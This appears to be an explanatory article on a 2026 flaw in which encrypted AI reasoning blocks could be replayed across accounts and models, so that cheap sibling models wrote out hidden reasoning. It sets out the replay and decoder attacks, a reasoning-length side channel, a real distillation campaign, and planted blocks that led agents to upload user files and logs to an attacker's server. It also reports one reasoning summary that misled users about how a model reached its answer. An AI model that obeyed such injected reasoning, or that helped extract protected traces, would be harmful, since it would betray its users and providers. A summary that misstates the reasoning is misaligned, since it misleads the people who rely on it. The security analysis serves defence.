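# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Patched the 2026 Encrypted Reasoning Flaw, and Whether Smaller Models Stayed Vulnerable

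## What are encrypted reasoning blocks, and why do AI companies send them to users?

An encrypted reasoning block is a string of unreadable characters that an AI company's server sends to a customer's software along with a model's answer. It contains the text the model wrote while working through the problem. The customer can't read the string and is only supposed to send it back with the next request so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all use these blocks. In 2026, researchers showed that a smaller model from the same company could often write out a block's contents in plain text, and by August the companies had patches in place. Accounts differ on how well the patches worked, particularly for the smaller models.

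### Traces, answers and summaries

Most current language models write a long working text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer a hard problem. In it they restate the question, try an approach, check it and perhaps abandon it, before writing the reply that the user sees. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, the trace can run from a few hundred tokens (the word fragments AI companies use to measure text) to tens of thousands.

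As the programmer Armin Ronacher explains in *What Is Reasoning* (2026), a model emits its reasoning trace as ordinary text in the same response as the answer, with markers in between, and software sorts the two into separate streams. Ronacher's example is a model whose format OpenAI has published, so for closed models this is partly an inference. If it holds for them, nothing in the text of a decrypted trace confines it to the model that wrote it.

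The "thinking" that users see on screen is usually a summary. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to the feature, the readable version is never the raw trace. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Customers pay for the full trace whether or not they see a summary, so the bill doesn't match the visible text. By default, most recent Claude models return no summary, only an empty field next to the encrypted copy of the trace. OpenAI and Google supply summaries on request.

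Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models returned a summary and an encrypted copy instead, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). OpenAI hid its models' reasoning from the start.

### Why the companies withhold the trace

OpenAI explained why it hides the reasoning trace from users when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It wanted to be able to monitor the trace, for example for signs that the model was manipulating its user. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI could not train it to keep the trace polite or within policy. Without that training, the trace may contain things OpenAI does not want to show anybody, so the company kept it for internal use. The announcement also cited user experience and "competitive advantage".

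Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took that last phrase to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies training their models on its reasoning work. Training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another is called distillation. AI companies routinely use it to make cheap versions of their own models, but it becomes a commercial threat when a competitor does it without permission.

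Reasoning traces are particularly good material for training a student model. A final answer gives the student a result to imitate, while a trace also contains the intermediate steps, including the stronger model's mistakes and how it corrected them. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026), the paper that made the flaw widely known, adds that a trace can expose how a company trains its models.

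There is some evidence that rival companies want this reasoning. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts on their models the same month, according to Just Security. These are the companies' own accounts, and only part of the traffic concerned reasoning. According to The Decoder, MiniMax sent more than 13 million of the requests and targeted programming and tool use. DeepSeek targeted reasoning steps most directly and sent around 150,000. Moonshot's 3.4 million included attempts to reconstruct Claude's thought processes, which a laboratory would try if it couldn't get the real ones.

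Companies also hide the trace because a model may work through dangerous material there and then refuse to give it in the answer. Publishing the trace would reveal that material anyway.

### One conversation, two turns

Customers' software sends requests to these models through an interface called an API, run by a provider (a company that runs a model and sells access to it). A stateless API keeps no record of the conversation between requests, so the customer's software has to keep the record and send all of it again with every request.

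*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives a worked example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's computer and calls a model on OpenAI's servers.

1. The user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Codex sends this to the server, together with its standing instructions and a list of the tools it can run.
2. The model reasons and concludes that it needs to see the file first. The server encrypts the trace and returns a short summary, the encrypted reasoning block, and a request to run a command that prints the file.
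3. Codex runs the command, adds the block and the file's contents to its record, and sends the whole record back. The server decrypts the block and puts the trace in front of the model again, in its old position. The model carries on.
4. The model finishes the diagram and says so, which ends the first turn.
5. The user answers that the diagram is missing the bike shed. Codex adds this to the record and sends everything once more, old block included.

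The block matters most in the third step. Without it, the model would receive the contents of a file with no record of why it had requested them, so Anthropic requires software to return the blocks while a tool call is in progress. Only some models read the old block in the fifth step. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 ignore reasoning from earlier turns by default, while GPT-5.6 reads it. Recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models also read it, but the small Claude Haiku models, up to version 4.5, do not.

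### Why not keep the trace on the server?

The provider could store the trace and give the customer an ID for it, an option that OpenAI and Google both offer. The customer's next request includes the ID of the previous response, and the server looks up the rest. The trace stays on the provider's servers, and there is much less to send. Bolin concedes that resending everything makes the total traffic grow with the square of the conversation's length, since each request repeats all the earlier ones.

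Codex resends everything anyway, mainly because of customers with Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not keep their data and so can't store their conversations under an ID. Instead, the customer keeps the reasoning as an encrypted block, and OpenAI keeps the key to decrypt it. When Codex sends the block back, the model can use its earlier reasoning without OpenAI having stored the conversation.

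Storage also costs money, and stored copies can be less convenient for the customer, as one developer complained on OpenAI's forum in *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*. At the time, OpenAI would not provide encrypted blocks for conversations it had stored, which broke the developer's routine of moving a conversation between projects or resuming one after 30 days.

If providers let customers see the traces, encryption would be unnecessary, because the software could store and return them as plain text. Goedecke, a software engineer, accepts that OpenAI may keep its traces secret but calls it "a bit underhanded" to advertise the newer API as simpler and more flexible when, in Goedecke's view, it exists to work around that secrecy. Goedecke is right on the technical point, as providers use the block to avoid both storing the trace and revealing it.

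OpenAI uses the same method for compaction, a service in which a model condenses a long conversation into an item that carries the context forward. OpenAI sends this item to the customer as an encrypted string.

### What the encryption guarantees

The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, which does two jobs with one secret key. It makes the text unreadable to anyone without the key, and it lets the holder of the key detect any change. In its general form the sender computes

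$$(C, T) = \mathrm{Encrypt}(K, N, A, P)$$

where $P$ is the plain text, $K$ the secret key and $N$ a number used only once. $C$ is the unreadable ciphertext and $T$ is a short tag, a kind of checksum that nobody can compute without the key. The receiver runs the reverse operation on $K$, $N$, $A$, $C$ and $T$, and gets back either $P$ or an error. Changing a single character of $C$ produces the error.

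The remaining letter, $A$, is the associated data, which the sender does not encrypt but does use to compute the tag. Decryption fails unless the receiver supplies exactly the same $A$. Suppose the server uses the customer's account number as $A$ and, when a block comes back, takes the account number from the login used for the new request. A block from another account then produces an error, even if nobody has altered it.

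No provider had published a detailed description of its scheme as of July 2026, so what outsiders know comes from experiments. The cryptographer Matthew Green examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's blocks in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). The blocks grew and shrank with the amount of reasoning, and the server rejected them if any of the encrypted-looking data was altered, which is how authenticated encryption should behave. Anthropic calls its version a "signature", but Green found no digital signature in it.

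So a customer can't alter a block, but the server may still accept a replayed one, meaning an unaltered block sent back somewhere other than where it came from. Similarly, a concert ticket that can't be forged will still get its holder into any concert if it has no date on it. Green reported in May 2026 that both companies' servers accepted replayed blocks.

Labelling the blocks does not prevent this by itself. According to Panfilov and colleagues, a block can carry a header naming, for instance, the model that produced it and the key that encrypts it. Even if the tag protects the header, the header travels with the block, so the two still match wherever the block is sent. The label helps only if the server compares it with the current request or recomputes the associated data from that request.

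Green concluded that each provider was probably using a single global key for all its customers. According to Bolin's post, however, OpenAI keeps "a ZDR customer's decryption key", which suggests that each customer with Zero Data Retention (ZDR) has their own. Both could be right. Green may not have tested ZDR accounts, or the server may use whichever key is identified in the block's header without checking which customer sent the request. In the second case, separate keys would not prevent replay.

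### Three kinds of portability

Panfilov and colleagues distinguish three ways a block can work outside its original place. Each has legitimate uses, though the case for some is much stronger than for others.

Portability across sessions means that a customer can reuse a block in a different conversation, or in a different order within the same one. Software routinely cuts old messages when a conversation gets too long, edits the history, or continues an old conversation as a new one. If the server required an exact match with the original, it would discard the reasoning each time.

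Portability across users means that a block from one customer's account works in another's. This kind of portability has fewer legitimate uses. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and it has made most of its models' blocks work on all three, so a company can move between them and continue the same conversation. The developer who wanted to switch projects mid-conversation had a similar need. But neither case requires a block to work in a stranger's account, because the same customer is using it before and after the move.

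Portability across models means that one model can read a block that another produced. A customer might plan a job with an expensive model, then hand the routine part to a smaller sibling model, a cheaper and less capable one from the same provider. A customer might also switch to a more capable model when a cheap one gets stuck. Some switches are automatic, such as when a safety filter stops one model and the software falls back on another. Google's developer guide, *Gemini thinking*, advises developers to keep sending the previous model's blocks after a switch and let Google's servers determine which ones are compatible.

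Panfilov and colleagues argue that storing the blocks with customers requires them to be portable in all three ways, which seems too strong. Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), from the security company where one of the paper's authors works, describes a weaker requirement, that a block must survive from one request to the next while staying opaque to the user. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that providers could have allowed decryption only in the original conversation with the original model, and say that most chose the simpler and more permissive arrangement. Providers could bind blocks to their context without storing anything, because every request already includes the customer's login, the name of the model and the conversation so far.

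## What was reported in May 2026, and how did the companies answer?

Matthew Green made the replay problem public on 29 May 2026, in a blog post first titled *Fooling around with encrypted reasoning blobs* and later renamed *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. The research was a hobby project. While connecting an AI agent to Claude, Green got an error message about a signature in one of Claude's "thinking" blocks. Signatures are meant to detect tampering, so Green guessed that tampering with the blocks must have security implications and spent a weekend looking for them. Codex did much of the work, using about 5 million tokens, though it stopped at one point until Green sent OpenAI photographs of a driver's license.

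### What the servers accepted

Green tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's blocks. The servers rejected altered blocks but accepted unaltered ones, even when Green moved them elsewhere in the same conversation, to a new conversation, or to a different account. OpenAI's servers also accepted blocks from a different OpenAI model. Green wrote that the Claude models "got fussy about this" but gave no details.

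Green inferred a single global key from the cross-account result. Authenticated encryption fails if the receiver uses the wrong key. If each account had its own key, and the server chose the key by checking who was logged in, a block from one account would have produced an error in another. It didn't, so the server must have had the right key regardless of which account sent the block. A single key for all accounts is the simplest explanation, though separate keys named in the blocks' headers would also fit.

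Green thought a global key might matter to customers with Zero Data Retention, because their blocks would be protected by the same key as everyone else's. According to Green, the companies didn't change that key often. Anyone who obtained it could read any block they found that used it.

Companies that build chat services on these APIs were also at risk. If a service passes on user input without checking it properly, a user could insert a reasoning block from elsewhere, and the model might treat it as its own earlier thinking. Green advised developers to filter user input.

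### A number from another account

A server might accept and decrypt a block but leave it out of the model's input, as some models' servers do with reasoning from earlier turns. Green therefore looked for signs of the replayed text in the answers. Usually there were none, but occasionally an answer contained something that could only have come from the block.

Green's published example used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In one conversation, the model reasoned about a social security number. Green replayed the resulting block in a new conversation on a different account, and the model wrote out the same number without being asked. The number evidently came from the block, since the model was very unlikely to produce the same one by chance.

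Green next tried to do this on demand. The plan was to make a model think about something very sensitive in one conversation, then persuade it in another to write out everything it had been thinking. This mostly failed. There was some evidence that the secrets went into the blocks, but if Green had also told the model to keep a secret from the user, it usually still withheld the secret after the block was moved to a new conversation. Green doesn't explain why. Perhaps the trace contained the instruction as well as the secret, so replaying one also replayed the other.

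Green remained convinced that the right wording existed and published partly so that somebody else could look for it. Green's claims in the post were modest. Green had made models think about particular things and then seen one of those things appear elsewhere, but had not read a trace whose contents were unknown in advance. The post also doesn't describe giving a strong model's block to a weaker model and asking the weaker one to copy it out, the step that later made extraction practical.

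### What the length of the reasoning gives away

The post also describes a side channel, unrelated to replay, that Green found in the amount of reasoning a model does. A side channel is a way of learning a secret from a by-product of a computation, such as how long it takes.

Suppose a company builds a chat service, puts a secret in the model's standing instructions, and tells the model never to reveal it. The model's visible answers don't give the secret away, but its hidden reasoning can still use it. A user can therefore set a task that takes a lot of reasoning if some part of the secret has one value and very little if it has the other. The visible answer is the same either way, but the user can work out the value by finding out whether the model reasoned for a long time.

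Green tried this on a one-byte secret, running ten trials for each of its eight bits (ones or zeros). In a chart that sorts the trials by amount of reasoning, the ones and zeros separate well enough to read the byte. The difference appeared in the size of the encrypted block, the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported, and the model's response time, which anyone with a stopwatch can measure through an ordinary chat window.

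At ten trials a bit, extracting a 1,000-character secret would take about 80,000 requests. Green was measuring how clear the signal was, and a real attacker could probably use fewer requests, but the attack would still be slow. When supermatou posted *Fooling around with encrypted reasoning blobs* on the forum Hacker News, one early commenter called the side channel "super cool" and "pretty impractical". Another was more interested in how the companies avoid storing conversations. None of the early comments treated replay as a serious danger.

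Better encryption wouldn't stop this leak, because encryption hides a trace's content but not its length. A provider could pad every block to the same size, but the bill and the response time would still vary. Green points out that the leak comes from the reasoning itself. Green's best suggestion was for the model to check whether it should reason about a request before doing so, but that check often requires reasoning too.

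Green also hoped to use the side channel to extract the standing instructions that OpenAI and Anthropic give their own models. Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both refused to help, so Green switched to Kimi 2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This produced several results that looked exciting but were false. Green concluded that the GPT and Claude models have no such instructions when a customer reaches them through the API, but will readily make some up when pressed. Green didn't try the ChatGPT and Claude websites, where the instructions do exist, so the method had worked on secrets added by an application's developer but remained untested on the providers' own.

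### The replies

Green reported both findings to OpenAI and Anthropic through their bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the report. Green sent the experiment scripts, "but too late". Anthropic said it saw no security implications in the side channel or the replays, though it might change its documentation to tell developers to be more careful. Green took these answers as permission to publish. Green's summary is the only source for the companies' answers.

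Green's post doesn't mention Google or its Gemini models, so Google apparently had no report from Green to answer.

In their August paper, Panfilov and colleagues write that, according to Green, "the providers" did not acknowledge any security implications. They put part of this claim in quotation marks, but the quoted words don't appear in Green's post, and Green attributes that view to Anthropic alone. OpenAI answered that it couldn't reproduce the problem, which isn't a judgment about whether the problem would matter. The paper's wording suggests that OpenAI understood the flaw in May and dismissed it, which Green's account doesn't support.

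### Were the replies reasonable?

In May, nobody had shown the companies a way to read a hidden trace at will. Green told readers to keep their expectations low and called Anthropic's answer quite reasonable. Green's main objection was that it relied on application developers to be careful.

How defensible OpenAI's answer is depends on what the company tried to reproduce. Getting a server to accept a block from another account seems to have been easy, and other researchers did it without trouble in July. But models revealed the contents only occasionally, so a tester could have tried several times and seen nothing. Bug bounty programs generally expect attacks to work more reliably than that. When OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty program for safety problems that March, it required one kind of attack, in which hostile text takes over a user's AI agent, to work at least half the time.

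The same program offered rewards for model outputs that return "proprietary information related to reasoning", which fairly describes what Green was trying to get. OpenAI was therefore already willing to pay for reports of this sort of leak, and it had good reason to run the scripts even if they came late. But the program excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Prompting a model to reveal its hidden reasoning could count as a jailbreak, so even a working demonstration might have led to a dispute over whether it was in scope.

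Anthropic responded with a broader claim that is harder to defend. The best argument for it is based on the blocks' intended purpose. According to *Thinking encryption*, a page in AWS's documentation for the Claude models it sells, the signature lets the API verify that Claude generated the block. A replayed block correctly passes that test because Claude did generate it. An attacker would also first need to obtain someone else's block.

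But Anthropic wanted to protect the reasoning as well as prove its origin. The April 2026 version of its *Building with extended thinking* told developers that showing a summary of the reasoning keeps its benefits "while preventing misuse". Customers who needed the full text had to ask the sales team. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also complained that a rival laboratory was trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. If the reasoning needs that much protection, it matters that the server will decrypt it for a stranger's account, even before anyone has found a prompt that makes the model repeat it. The claim of "no security implications" went beyond the evidence, though "we have seen no practical attack" would have been accurate.

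The proposed documentation change would have helped only in some cases. A warning can lead developers to filter users' input or keep secrets out of a model's instructions, but it does not stop a developer who replays blocks on purpose.

Green recommended that both companies manage their keys better and stop blocks from working in other sessions or accounts, on the principle that a weakness is better fixed before anyone exploits it. This was sound advice, and restricting blocks to one account would have inconvenienced customers little. But customers could still have replayed their own blocks to a smaller sibling model, and Green made no specific recommendation about replay between models. Declining to pay a bounty was reasonable given what the companies had seen, but it was much less reasonable to leave blocks usable across unrelated accounts when Green had already seen a social security number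 pass from one account to another.

### Confirmation in July

Others soon followed up on the post. *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* reported that the session logs Claude Code saves on the user's computer contained a 600-character signature where the reasoning should have been. This shows that the blocks accumulate in ordinary files that people can copy or publish, though it doesn't show whether they can be replayed. In July, Wang (2026), an independent researcher who credited Green's post as an inspiration, began a project to find out whether Claude's blocks still carried the real reasoning trace.

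Panfilov and colleagues provided the strongest confirmation. They ran their tests in early July, about five weeks after Green's post, and found that blocks worked across sessions and users at all three companies, so the problem extended to Google. They also tested every pairing of six models from each company to see whether one model would respond to the contents of a block that another had generated. This is a stricter test than checking whether the server returns an error.

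Each Gemini model in the test could use the blocks of all the others. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models could use each other's blocks and those of the older models, but the older models could use only their own. Each Claude model could use the blocks of all the others except Claude Fable 5, whose blocks worked only in Fable 5.

The Claude result is hard to reconcile with Green's remark that the Claude models didn't always work with each other's blocks. Green doesn't say which models were involved. Anthropic may have relaxed a check between May and July. Or Green may have used Claude models that drop reasoning from earlier turns, so that a replayed block in the wrong position has no effect. The July tests included more than one position.

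The work published in July did not settle whether the providers use a single global key. Snyk, which employs one of the paper's authors, wrote that later work had confirmed Green's suspicion that they do, but the paper says only that they "appear to be" using one. The evidence was again that blocks from one account worked in another, which could also happen with separate keys.

On 11 August, Green wrote in a note added to the top of the original post that a group of European researchers had turned the idea into "a real working attack".

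## How could a smaller model reveal a larger model's reasoning?

Green showed in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that hidden text could pass from one conversation to another, but had little success in getting a model to repeat it on demand. Panfilov and colleagues solved this problem by using a second model. Their paper of 10 August 2026 describes taking a reasoning block from a strong model, sending it unaltered to a smaller sibling model, and getting the sibling to copy the reasoning into its visible answer. The companies changed their systems in response, so the attack had stopped working by the time the paper came out.

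Getting the strong model to reveal its own hidden reasoning is possible but difficult. Providers train their best models to refuse such requests, and filters may also screen incoming requests and check whether answers repeat the hidden text. Cheaper models often had weaker defenses, yet the server would decrypt the strong model's encrypted reasoning for them too.

The smaller model only has to copy text that the server has already placed in its context, without breaking any encryption. Copying takes far less ability than writing the reasoning, so a model that can't solve a hard problem may still be able to copy a stronger model's solution.

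### A factoring example

In a post on Snyk's website, Panfilov and colleagues illustrate the attack with a question about the largest prime divisor of 8139881. The user asks Claude Opus 4.8 and gets a long encrypted string along with a short answer, that 8139881 = 1627 × 5003 and the largest prime divisor is therefore 5003. Opus has the reasoning in plain text, in which it tries 3, 7, 11, 13 and other small primes before it reaches 1627.

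In a second session, the attacker sends the same string to Claude Haiku 4.5, a much cheaper model. Haiku receives the trial divisions in plain text, as though it had written them. It copies them into its answer, so the attacker can read which primes Opus tried and in what order.

The second session doesn't use Opus, so Opus's training to refuse makes no difference. If Anthropic monitored Opus for attempts to extract its reasoning, the company would see only a question about arithmetic.

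The post's simplified diagram shows the encrypted block and the copied text as the same length, 36,180 characters. A real block would normally be longer than the text inside it.

The attack was also cheap. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 traces with Haiku 4.5 would have cost about $720, or 7 cents each, assuming 12,000 input and 12,000 output tokens per trace. That excludes the cost of generating the reasoning with the strong model, which an attacker who used blocks from other people's published logs wouldn't have had to pay.

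### Which models could read which blocks

The attack depended on the server passing one model's reasoning to another. In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues tested 36 model pairs per company, including each model paired with its own reasoning blocks. The table gives the full results.

| Company | Models tested | Whose blocks each model could use | Working pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Fable 5 could use blocks from all six. The other five could use all except Fable 5's. | 31 of 36 |
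| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o4-mini | The three GPT-5.6 models could use blocks from all six. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini could each use only their own. | 21 of 36 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite, Robotics 1.6 | Every model could use blocks from all six. | 36 of 36 |

The exception for Fable 5 was deliberate. According to Anthropic's migration guide for developers moving to newer models, blocks from Fable 5 are tied to the model that produced them. Only Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version for approved customers that has the same capabilities, can use them. Other models "silently ignore them", so a customer who sends a Fable 5 block to Haiku gets an ordinary reply and no error. The guide doesn't explain whether the server refuses to decrypt the block or decrypts it and discards the contents, but Haiku doesn't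 receive the reasoning in either case.

The restriction applies only to customers who move down from Fable 5, who lose the earlier reasoning. Those who move up from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 can keep it. Anthropic advises developers to remove the reasoning blocks before moving down. Fable 5 also has safety classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and responses and can block the extraction of reasoning, among other things.

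So by July Anthropic already had a way to keep one model's reasoning from the rest of the family, and customers who switched down from that model lost its earlier reasoning. Anthropic had not applied this to Opus 4.8, though it was also an expensive model with reasoning worth protecting.

OpenAI's older models were restricted too, but probably not for security. Newer models need to read old blocks so that customers can upgrade mid-conversation, but few customers would want GPT-5 mini to continue the work of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may never have added support for older models reading newer blocks.

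### Choosing the decoder

The decoder model receives a replayed block and writes out its contents. For each company, Panfilov and colleagues looked for the weakest model that could do this.

For Claude, the researchers used Haiku 4.5, the least capable model available. They needed only a simple jailbreak, and the same prompt worked for all the Claude traces in their main test. Haiku 4.5 drops reasoning from earlier turns but reads reasoning from a turn that is still in progress.

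For Gemini, the researchers used Gemini Robotics 1.6, a model intended for robots. It could read blocks from both the 2.5 and 3 series, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did not respond to 2.5 blocks.

OpenAI's decoder, GPT-5.6 Luna, was the hardest to use. Panfilov and colleagues couldn't use the older small models, the obvious choice, because those could read only their own blocks and not GPT-5.6 Sol's. Luna, part of OpenAI's newest generation, was the least capable model that could read everything. The researchers had to word their requests differently for different blocks, make several attempts, and find ways around OpenAI's safeguards against distillation. The limits on the older models made the attack more laborious, whether or not OpenAI had intended that, but didn't prevent it.

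A block is generally only as safe as the least resistant model that can read it. Even if Anthropic had trained Opus 4.8 to refuse every request for its reasoning, the reasoning could still have leaked through Haiku. If blocks work across a whole family, the provider has to defend every model in it, including old ones it no longer improves, and each new cheap model is another possible decoder. Panfilov and colleagues urge providers to watch their least capable and oldest models closely. Providers can instead let fewer models read each block, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

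A model's resistance to this attack depends on how thorough its refusal training is, not on its price or general ability. Cheap models tend to make good decoders because providers build them for speed and low cost and often give them fewer safeguards, but a capable model without thorough refusal training would also make a good decoder.

### How accurate were the copies?

Panfilov and colleagues couldn't compare the decoded text with the original, since only the companies have the original. They compared lengths instead, by working out a ratio for each trace:

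$$r = \frac{\text{tokens in the decoded text}}{\text{reasoning tokens billed for the original}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the copy is as long as the original. Different models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so the researchers sent each decoded trace back to the model that produced the original and used that model's count.

The test covered 17 models from the three companies, with 120 problems per model from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the median ratio was 1.00 for all three companies, and 82% to 89% of the decoded traces were within 5% of the original length. The decoded text was about five times as long as the summary the provider showed the user. Models could generate at most 12,000 tokens, so the test didn't cover the very long traces that some problems require.

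Matching length does not prove matching wording. If Haiku had written 1637 instead of 1627 in the factoring example, the copy would probably have had the same number of tokens, but the arithmetic would have been wrong. A decoder could also replace one sentence with another of similar length, or correct a mistake the strong model made. The post on Snyk's website describes the copies as good enough to treat as the original, but the researchers acknowledge in the paper that they can't guarantee an exact match.

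The decoders' output was within 5% of the original token count on more than four-fifths of the traces, which still suggests that they were mostly copying. A model inventing plausible reasoning would have no information about whether the real trace had 800 tokens or 8,000, and a model paraphrasing the trace would usually produce something shorter. The decoders may have made small errors that a token count can't reveal.

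In *EchoCoT*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026) score length and word-for-word agreement separately for open models, whose true traces are available for comparison. They note that identical text can have different token counts if the counting methods differ.

One trace that Luna decoded from GPT-5 was clipped, ungrammatical and in places barely readable, and Panfilov and colleagues point out that other researchers had reported similar oddities in OpenAI's models. This is some further evidence that Luna did not invent the text, because an invented explanation would probably have been tidier.

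Another example is a geometry problem from a 2025 mathematics competition. The summary of Opus 4.8's reasoning describes an orderly solution that starts from the side lengths and angles. In the decoded trace, Opus recognizes the problem and gives the correct answer, 60, before doing any of the work. If the decoded trace is accurate, the summary misled users about how Opus reached its answer. But this conclusion depends on the wording and order of the decoded text, which the length test can't confirm.

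In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) repeated the length check in September on a large set of mathematics questions, using Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the flaw was still open. Luna decoded blocks from GPT-5 mini, and Haiku 4.5 decoded blocks from Claude Sonnet 4.6. More than 99% of the traces matched the reported token counts, within 1% or three tokens for Claude and 64 tokens for GPT-5 mini. The tolerance for GPT-5 mini was 64 tokens because OpenAI rounds the number it reports.

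These figures are better than those from the Codeforces test, but the task was easier. The median Claude trace had only 175 tokens at the ordinary setting and 430 at the highest, so the decoders had much less text to get wrong. The two papers also share an author and a method. Javaheri and colleagues again had no original text to compare with, so their result makes it more likely that the decoders worked reliably on short traces but adds little evidence about whether they recovered the exact wording.

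How much small errors matter depends on what the copy is for. A company that trains its own model on thousands of decoded traces can tolerate occasional wrong words. But one wrong character makes a password useless, so accuracy matters more for the credentials that Panfilov and colleagues recovered from published logs. Exact wording also matters for their other finding, because they relied partly on shared phrases when they compared Claude's reasoning with that of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

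### Harmful detail behind a safe answer

Providers hide the reasoning partly because a model may work through dangerous material in it before giving a harmless answer. Anyone who decodes the block can read that material.

Panfilov and colleagues tested this with a question about car theft. They got Opus 4.8 to reason at length about which cars are easy to steal and why, but to answer only with advice for manufacturers. The visible answer was harmless, so a filter that checked only that answer would not have flagged it. When Haiku 4.5 decoded the encrypted reasoning block, the decoded text included vulnerable makes and the weaknesses that thieves exploit.

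This was a single example, and much of the information about car theft was already public. It shows that harmful material can leak through the reasoning even when the answer contains none, but not how often this would happen with more dangerous subjects. A model may refuse a request about weapons before reasoning about the details, and the block would then contain little of use. The attacker needs a question that gets the model to reason through the problem and then give a harmless answer.

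### Instructions hidden in a block

In the last of these attacks, the attacker gets a model to produce an encrypted block that contains an instruction, then plants the block in a session that somebody else will continue. The victim can't inspect the block. When they resume the session, the server decrypts it and the model treats the instruction as part of its own earlier reasoning. This is a form of prompt injection, in which hostile text in a model's input changes what the model does for its user. Models are more likely to follow an instruction that appears to be their own reasoning than one on a web page.

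In a first demonstration, Panfilov and colleagues had o4-mini reason about an instruction to upload copies of presentations to an outside server. They then gave the block to GPT-5.6 Sol, along with an unrelated request for a script to add a slide to a presentation. Sol's script added the slide and uploaded the file.

A second, more realistic test used a recorded session in which Claude Opus 4.7 had been working on PostTrainBench, a benchmark where AI agents spend hours training other models. The researchers inserted, near the end of the session, a block written by Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.7 continued the session, it kept a log of its research methods and uploaded the log to the attacker's server after every change.

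Panfilov and colleagues write that the first attack leaves nothing in plain text for a monitor to catch, but this is true only of the instruction, not its effects. The script that Sol gave the user contained the upload, so anyone who read the code could have found it. Opus 4.7 had to carry out its uploads, so software that watched the agent's network traffic could have noticed them. The attack is most dangerous for people who run an agent's code without checking it, or who monitor only the conversation.

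The attack also requires the victim to continue someone else's session. Most chatbot users never do this, but researchers might do it to avoid repeating an expensive run, and colleagues at a company might do it to share work. Binding blocks to the account that created them would stop a stranger from planting one. Fable 5's restriction would not, because it limits which models can read Fable 5's blocks but still lets Fable 5 read blocks from other Claude models.

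## Was the flaw exploited before it was closed?

The flaw was exploited before it was closed, at least at OpenAI. The company announced on 30 September 2026 that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The earliest activity it found dated from the first week of July, when Panfilov and colleagues were running their own tests. It is much less clear whether anyone used replay on Claude in the same way, though other groups tried to get Claude's reasoning by simpler means.

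### The July campaign

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators copied an encrypted reasoning block from one conversation and got a model in another conversation to write out the block's contents. They did not break the encryption, get into a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. The blocks presumably came from the operators' own requests, so the loss was OpenAI's rather than its customers'.

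Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed a low level of activity on 1 July. The activity grew until 24 and 25 July, when about 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the extraction pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it "fully disrupted" the operation.

At the peak, users sent an average of four prompts each. With so few prompts from each, the accounts look ordinary, and a per-account limit would hardly have slowed the work.

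The figures are for prompts, not successful extractions, so the amount of reasoning the operators obtained is unknown. They may have obtained far fewer traces than prompts, since Panfilov and colleagues often needed several attempts to decode a GPT trace. But distillation doesn't require very many traces. In an experiment cited by Panfilov and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues sent 10,000 prompts to GPT-5.4 mini and trained a separate model to guess the hidden reasoning from the visible answers and summaries. A small Qwen model trained on these reconstructions scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, against 68.4% for one trained on the answers alone. Genuine traces should be at least as useful as reconstructions, though a gain for a small, older model may not carry over to a leading one.

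Johnson doesn't say which model did the decoding, so the campaign confirms that outsiders exploited replay between conversations, but not that they used a smaller sibling model.

OpenAI called the method "novel", and it may not have been used in a real attack before, but Green had reported the central weakness to OpenAI before the end of May. OpenAI would have prevented this campaign if, in June, it had followed Green's advice to stop blocks from working in other sessions.

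OpenAI responded to the campaign by banning the accounts, tightening its controls on sign-ups and infrastructure, and expanding its network monitoring. It also fixed what Johnson describes as a bug that let users decrypt one conversation's data in another. OpenAI shared information about the incident with groups including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. It said the same vulnerability exists in other AI models.

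### How long was the flaw usable?

The dates overlap closely enough that it helps to see them in order.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 May | Green publishes the replay finding, having already reported it to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 1 July | Earliest suspicious activity that OpenAI later identified |
| Early July | Panfilov and colleagues test blocks from all three companies |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases its Kimi K3 model |
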